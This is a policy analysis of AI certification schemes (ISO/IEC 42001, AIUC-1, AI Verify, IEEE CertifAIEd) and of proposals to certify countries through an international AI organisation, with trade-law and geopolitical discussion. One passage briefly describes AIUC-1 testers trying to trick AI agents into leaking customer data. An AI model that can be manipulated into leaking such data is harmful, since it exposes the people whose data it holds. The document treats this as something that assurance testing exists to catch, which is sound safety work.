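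Several large developers are certified. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, received its certificate in November 2024, three months after Alibaba Cloud, and its auditors found no problems when they returned a year later. The AWS certificate covered four services:

- Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models;
- Q Business, an assistant for office work;
- Textract, which extracts text from documents;
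- Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

A customer using a different Amazon AI service couldn't rely on that certificate. Even for Bedrock, it does not vouch for a model's answers.

AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* also lists a certificate for Anthropic, which it dates to January 2025, and one for IBM's Granite models. It calls Anthropic's the first, which can't be right given the earlier dates for Alibaba and Amazon. It doesn't give the scope of either one, so a buyer would need to see the certificates.

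Some firms sell AI audits without any accreditation. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of such firms, and IAF (2025) quoted Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, a Canadian adviser, who cautioned against cheap unaccredited certificates. BSI and IAF both benefit if buyers insist on accreditation, but their warnings are reasonable because the Munich hospital has no practical way to check an unknown auditor in Melbourne.

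### Three other schemes

IEEE CertifAIEd, AIUC-1 and AI Verify assess AI products more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. IEEE is an international association of engineers. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is an American start-up that works on insurance for AI agents. A Singapore government agency set up the foundation that runs AI Verify.

| Scheme | Owner | What it covers | Who assesses | Recognition elsewhere |
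|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the IEC own the standard only | An organisation's management of AI | An independent certifier, accredited or not | Regional accreditation arrangement in Asia-Pacific; Europe and China have adopted the standard |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE | An AI product or system | An assessor whom IEEE has authorised | No known acceptance by a government |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AI agents and the safeguards around them | An approved outside auditor, plus technical tests | Published comparisons with other frameworks; no known acceptance by a government |
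| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation | An AI system | Usually the developer | Published comparisons with American and ISO frameworks |

CertifAIEd assessors judge a system on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the same name, so a buyer should check whether a certificate belongs to the hiring software or to someone who works on it. Because IEEE authorises the assessors itself, a foreign buyer has to trust IEEE without the outside check on certifiers that accreditation provides.

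AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, dates from 2025. Auditors review a company's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, such as by tricking it into revealing customer data. The certificate lasts a year, but the company has to repeat the tests every three months to keep it. Because an insurer loses money when an agent it covers causes damage, AIUC has a better reason to be strict than a certifier that only collects fees. But AIUC also writes the standard and gains business when more companies adopt it.

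AI Verify, which Singapore introduced in 2022, gives developers free software for testing a system's fairness, robustness and explainability, along with questions about how they built and manage it. Developers get a report they can show to customers, but AI Verify does not issue certificates. In ISO's terms this is first-party assessment, so a buyer abroad still has to decide whether to believe the developer.

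### What a crosswalk does

When frameworks overlap, governments and private bodies often publish a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. In October 2023, Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST framework is voluntary and groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

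AI Verify, for example, calls for the hiring-software company to test whether its system treats groups differently. NIST's framework calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and to document the results. A crosswalk puts the two requirements side by side, so the company can see that one set of tests may serve for both. This saves work, especially for a small company that would otherwise have to study each framework from the beginning.

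But the crosswalk only compares requirements, not the evidence that a company meets them. The company might have chosen a measure of fairness that made its system look good, or tested on applicants unlike those in Chicago. NIST's framework sets no pass mark for bias, and NIST doesn't certify companies against it, so there is no American certificate for Singapore to accept. Neither government promised to rely on assessments done for the other.

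American law can also require an independent assessor, which AI Verify doesn't provide. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York City law that lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The Melbourne company's own AI Verify report would not satisfy that law, even if everything in the report matched American requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't satisfy it either.

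### Testing a system that reads faces

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, examined how far a developer can get by assessing its own product. They used the AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire in which the assessor must support each answer with test results and documents.

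Their system came from RIOT, an art installation that reads a viewer's face through a webcam and changes the film according to the emotion it detects. The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt it. An earlier assessment had found that the data varied too little in race, age and other characteristics to show whether the system worked equally well for everyone. The researchers adapted the training and test data, improved the model and assessed it again. The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

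These are only two of the catalogue's six areas. The others are transparency, data protection, safety and security, and autonomy and control. Some of these carried the same medium level of risk, but the researchers did not have time to assess them. They also rebuilt, tested and passed the system themselves, so even "self-certification" overstates what they did.

The trial is still a good argument for testing. It revealed performance problems that a review of documents alone could have missed, and fixing them improved the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might have shown that the developer had a sensible testing procedure without showing how well the system read different faces.

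Passing the catalogue's assessment did not show that the system complied with the EU's AI Act. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the Act's text was final, and the European standards that would give a presumption of conformity were incomplete. Autischer and colleagues therefore regard the catalogue as useful preparation for a legal assessment.

If the duties applied today, a notified body would have to examine the system, even if its developer had given it a perfect score. This is because the Act treats emotion recognition as a biometric use and the technical standards are still missing.

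### Should one system cover companies and products?

One remedy is to use both kinds of certificate. The Munich hospital would receive one showing that the Melbourne company manages AI properly and another showing that a particular version of the hiring software passed agreed tests. Global accreditation would cover both certifiers, so the hospital wouldn't have to investigate either.

According to IAF, the Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. The pilot assessed organisations against the draft standard and separately reviewed AI products and services under the rules for product certification. ISO (2025) notes that certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into wider schemes for AI products. Faveri and colleagues want standards bodies to make certification and assurance "the unifying layer" in a field they consider increasingly fragmented, with more than 1,400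 standards on AI and related subjects.

The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to test advanced AI well enough. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, favour international technical standards, but they accept that a model may behave differently under prompts or conditions that its certifier never tried. They propose a machine-readable label for each version of a system, which helps when systems change. The label would include standard measures of bias and energy use and a record of where the data came from. Public buyers could require such labels, much as American agencies came to require lists of the components in software. The labels wouldn't settle how much bias is acceptable, which Wasi and colleagues leave to each country's laws.

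The objection is much stronger for some products than for others. Hiring software does one job, so a certifier can run the same 10,000 applications through every new version and compare the results for men and women. It could do this automatically after small updates and withdraw the certificate if the results got worse. An agent that reads email, writes code and makes purchases could fail in far more ways than a certifier could list. Repeating the tests every three months, as AIUC-1 requires, catches only the failures someone thought to test for.

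Governments in the Common Criteria, a security certification arrangement, kept recognising each other's in-depth evaluations only where they had agreed on detailed tests. AI certifiers could likewise start with joint certificates for narrow systems such as hiring software and face recognition. For advanced models, peer evaluators could confirm that a certifier in Melbourne had followed its test method correctly, but they couldn't tell a hospital whether a model that passed was safe to use.

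## Would certifying countries work better than certifying companies?

A certificate for the Melbourne company's hiring software covers one company or one product, so certifiers have to repeat the work for every other AI developer in Australia. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries such as Australia instead. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would check how well each country oversees its developers, and countries that passed would refuse AI goods from those that failed.

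In aviation, shipping and banking, governments already do something close to certifying countries. A similar scheme for AI could spread minimum rules, but it would do less to spare exporters repeated assessments. It would also probably split in two unless the United States and China both joined.

### From minimum standards to an import ban

The proposal has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, starting with threats to public safety. Each can set stricter rules at home.
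2. Each government writes the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models that take more than about 10²⁴ computing operations to train, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. New liability laws would penalise irresponsible development.
3. The IAIO audits the government. It checks that the laws exist and that the regulator can enforce them.
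4. It certifies countries that pass. A country with few experts can ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but must still punish violations itself.
5. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop selling those countries chips and other AI inputs.

Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold for models that is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53, although they expected to adjust it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists other treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

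The IAIO could make the import ban a condition of certification. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave the job to others. If every member had already written the ban into law, punishment would happen by default, and members would have to act together to prevent it. But fewer governments might sign up, and if one large market left, others could follow.

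### Why countries, and why not armies

Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries rather than firms mainly to protect secrets. International inspectors who examined the most advanced developers could learn how to copy their models. Under this scheme, a national regulator would inspect the developers, and the IAIO would examine the regulator. National regulators can also act quickly against a local firm, and governments keep some freedom over how they meet the standards. The FDA did something similar on a small scale when it assessed European medicine inspectorates one by one.

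The drawback of certifying countries is that careful developers in uncertified countries lose their export markets because of their governments' failings, while careless developers in certified countries keep theirs until their regulators notice the problem.

The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues give three reasons: private firms were doing most of the leading work, governments were already discussing civilian rules, and arms control is slow and often fails. They hope civilian rules will later influence military ones. But a government could move its riskiest projects into a defence laboratory, outside the IAIO's authority.

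### Aircraft, ships and banks

The proposal borrows from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards for air safety, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) does the same for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering.

| Body | What it audits | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | A state's aviation laws, licensing and handling of safety problems | Other states may ban its airlines |
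| IMO | How a state applies international shipping rules | Foreign ports may delay, detain or refuse its ships |
| FATF | A state's laws on 40 recommendations, and whether they achieve 11 outcomes | A place on the "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks and governments more cautious |

None of the three can force a state to change, so they rely on other governments to act on their findings. In aviation, the United States also runs its own assessments of foreign regulators.

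An ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016 led to real changes. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, while France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. ICAO then declared a significant safety concern resolved. But this didn't oblige anyone to admit Kyrgyz airlines, and the EU, which had banned them in 2006, still banned them in 2025.

Iran responded much less to the FATF. In 2016 it agreed to a reform plan, and the FATF suspended the penalties it had asked governments to apply. Iran missed the deadline in 2018, and in 2020 the FATF restored the penalties in full because Iran had not adopted two UN treaties, one on organised crime and one on terrorist financing. Iran approved them only in 2025, with reservations. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of the world's banking, so the FATF had little left to threaten it with. Powerful Iranians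 also objected to the rules themselves, whereas Kyrgyzstan needed expertise.

The overall figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what happened to money laundering. They also point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, but better aircraft must explain much of this improvement.

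### Can auditors check a regulator without learning secrets?

Keeping the IAIO out of AI companies protects their secrets, but it also makes cheating easier to hide. An auditor who sees only the regulator's files has to trust that the regulator is honest. That may be acceptable between Australia and Britain, but the United States and China would want more evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance while protecting confidential information. Three are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined government could probably get around these until researchers solve a number of technical problems. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could start fairly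 soon, but their effectiveness is unclear.

Setting the standards also requires secret information. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the computing threshold for requiring a licence becomes too high, but the IAIO won't know unless someone tells it. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings, like those that intelligence services give the UN's nuclear inspectors, though they don't expect this to solve the problem fully.

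Even an honest regulator can't guarantee that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet serve as a "certification" of safety.

### Can customs officers find the AI in a product?

The import ban would be easiest to apply to AI products themselves. If the Melbourne company built its hiring software on a model from an uncertified country, it could declare this, and a regulator could check its records. Developers can also mark digital files to show their origin. But a company that downloaded a model and retrained it might be able to hide its origin.

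Trager and colleagues go further and propose that the ban cover any AI used in developing a product. An engineer might use a foreign chatbot to improve the waterproof seal on a heart monitor patch, and nobody could discover this by examining the patch. Forest certification follows wood from company to company, but a chatbot's advice leaves no such trail. Governments would have to rely on suppliers' declarations, backed by penalties for lying. A ban limited to AI software and services would be much easier to enforce.

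### Would the ban survive trade law?

Trager and colleagues think certifying countries would probably work better than certifying companies. WTO rules allow governments to restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. Judges would weigh the importance of a ban's aim, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

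There are good reasons to be less confident:

- An exporter's government could argue that certifying individual companies would restrict trade less, since it would let careful developers in uncertified countries keep selling.
- The IAIO's standards might not count as international. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges held that an international standards body must be open to all members. An IAIO that began as an invitation-only club would fail that test.
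- The exception for national security is narrower than it looks. It lets a government do what it "considers necessary", but only in certain circumstances, such as war or an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that judges may check whether those circumstances exist.

A ban on AI software from uncertified countries seems defensible if the IAIO is open to everyone. A ban on ordinary goods designed with the help of AI would be harder to defend, because they may be no more dangerous than other goods.

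### Two blocs and one exporter

The hardest requirement to meet is that the major powers join. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a White House official said the United States would press other G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada was expected to argue for more attention to safety. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI that month. Holding a dialogue is a much smaller commitment than letting a rival help audit your regulator, and China already has the World AI Cooperation Organization, which could host a second scheme.

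Suppose bloc A founds an IAIO and bans AI goods from uncertified countries. Bloc B has to decide whether to join or start its own scheme with a similar ban. Country C exports to both. The figures are invented, in billions of euros a year:

- B gains 50 from trade in AI goods with A, and 15 from trade with C.
- C gains 30 from trade with A and 20 from trade with B, and each certificate costs it 2.
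- Joining would cost B an amount *J*, which includes changing its rules and any secrets that auditors might learn.

If A lets other members keep trading with B, B loses only its trade with A by staying out, so it joins if *J* < 50. If A makes the ban a condition of certification, C has to choose between the blocs and chooses A, because its trade with A is worth more. B then loses 65 by staying out, so it joins if *J* < 65.

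| Outcome | C's trade with A | C's trade with B | Cost of certificates | C's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scheme | 30 | 20 | 2 | 48 |
| Two schemes, and C may join both | 30 | 20 | 4 | 46 |
| Two schemes, and C must choose | 30 | 0 | 2 | 28 |

If *J* is 60, the compulsory ban produces one regime and the voluntary ban produces two. If *J* is 80, both bans produce two regimes, and C loses another 18 under the compulsory ban. The compulsory ban therefore makes a single regime more likely but does more damage if the scheme splits. Even under the voluntary ban, C would lose more from a split than the table shows, because it would have to keep B's AI out of the goods it sells to A.

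Between the United States and China, *J* is probably high because each would worry about what the auditors might learn. A would also lose its trade with B, so B might doubt that A would keep the ban in place. Australia, which depends on both countries, would have good reason to oppose a compulsory ban until both had joined.

### Later versions

Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major players could start the regime and use trade to attract others. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set AI rules and standards (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). A coalition of allies would share secrets more readily, but countries outside it would have less reason to see its rules as legitimate.

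Some later proposals would have inspectors examine companies more directly. Scholefield and colleagues want a network of national AI safety institutes to audit models, security and company governance, with the power to pause development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would help harmonise national rules and could eventually inspect data centres. Both would give outsiders better evidence than a regulator's files, but with a greater risk of exposing secrets.

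Common standards may be hard to write even for countries that broadly agree. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 127 prohibitions and found that some countries ban uses of AI outright while others allow them under conditions. A treaty that takes one of these approaches is hard to fit into laws that take the other. The IAIO could reduce this problem by auditing the results of each country's laws instead of their wording, as the FATF partly does.

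### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the announcement, lists four aims: that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good.

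The compact includes independent checks, but the announcement doesn't mention countries accepting each other's checks. If British experts examined an American developer, France could still insist on its own examination. The announcement also doesn't propose auditing governments or restricting trade with those that fall short.

Britain could add recognition later, and some of the groundwork exists. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. A ten-member network of AI institutes, which includes the United States and the EU but not China, finished its first shared guidance on evaluations in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier for France to rely on a British test.

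But Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Trager and colleagues instead assumed that countries would regulate their developers first and the IAIO would then check how well they did it. Without a licensing law for advanced AI, Britain would have little for the IAIO to certify.
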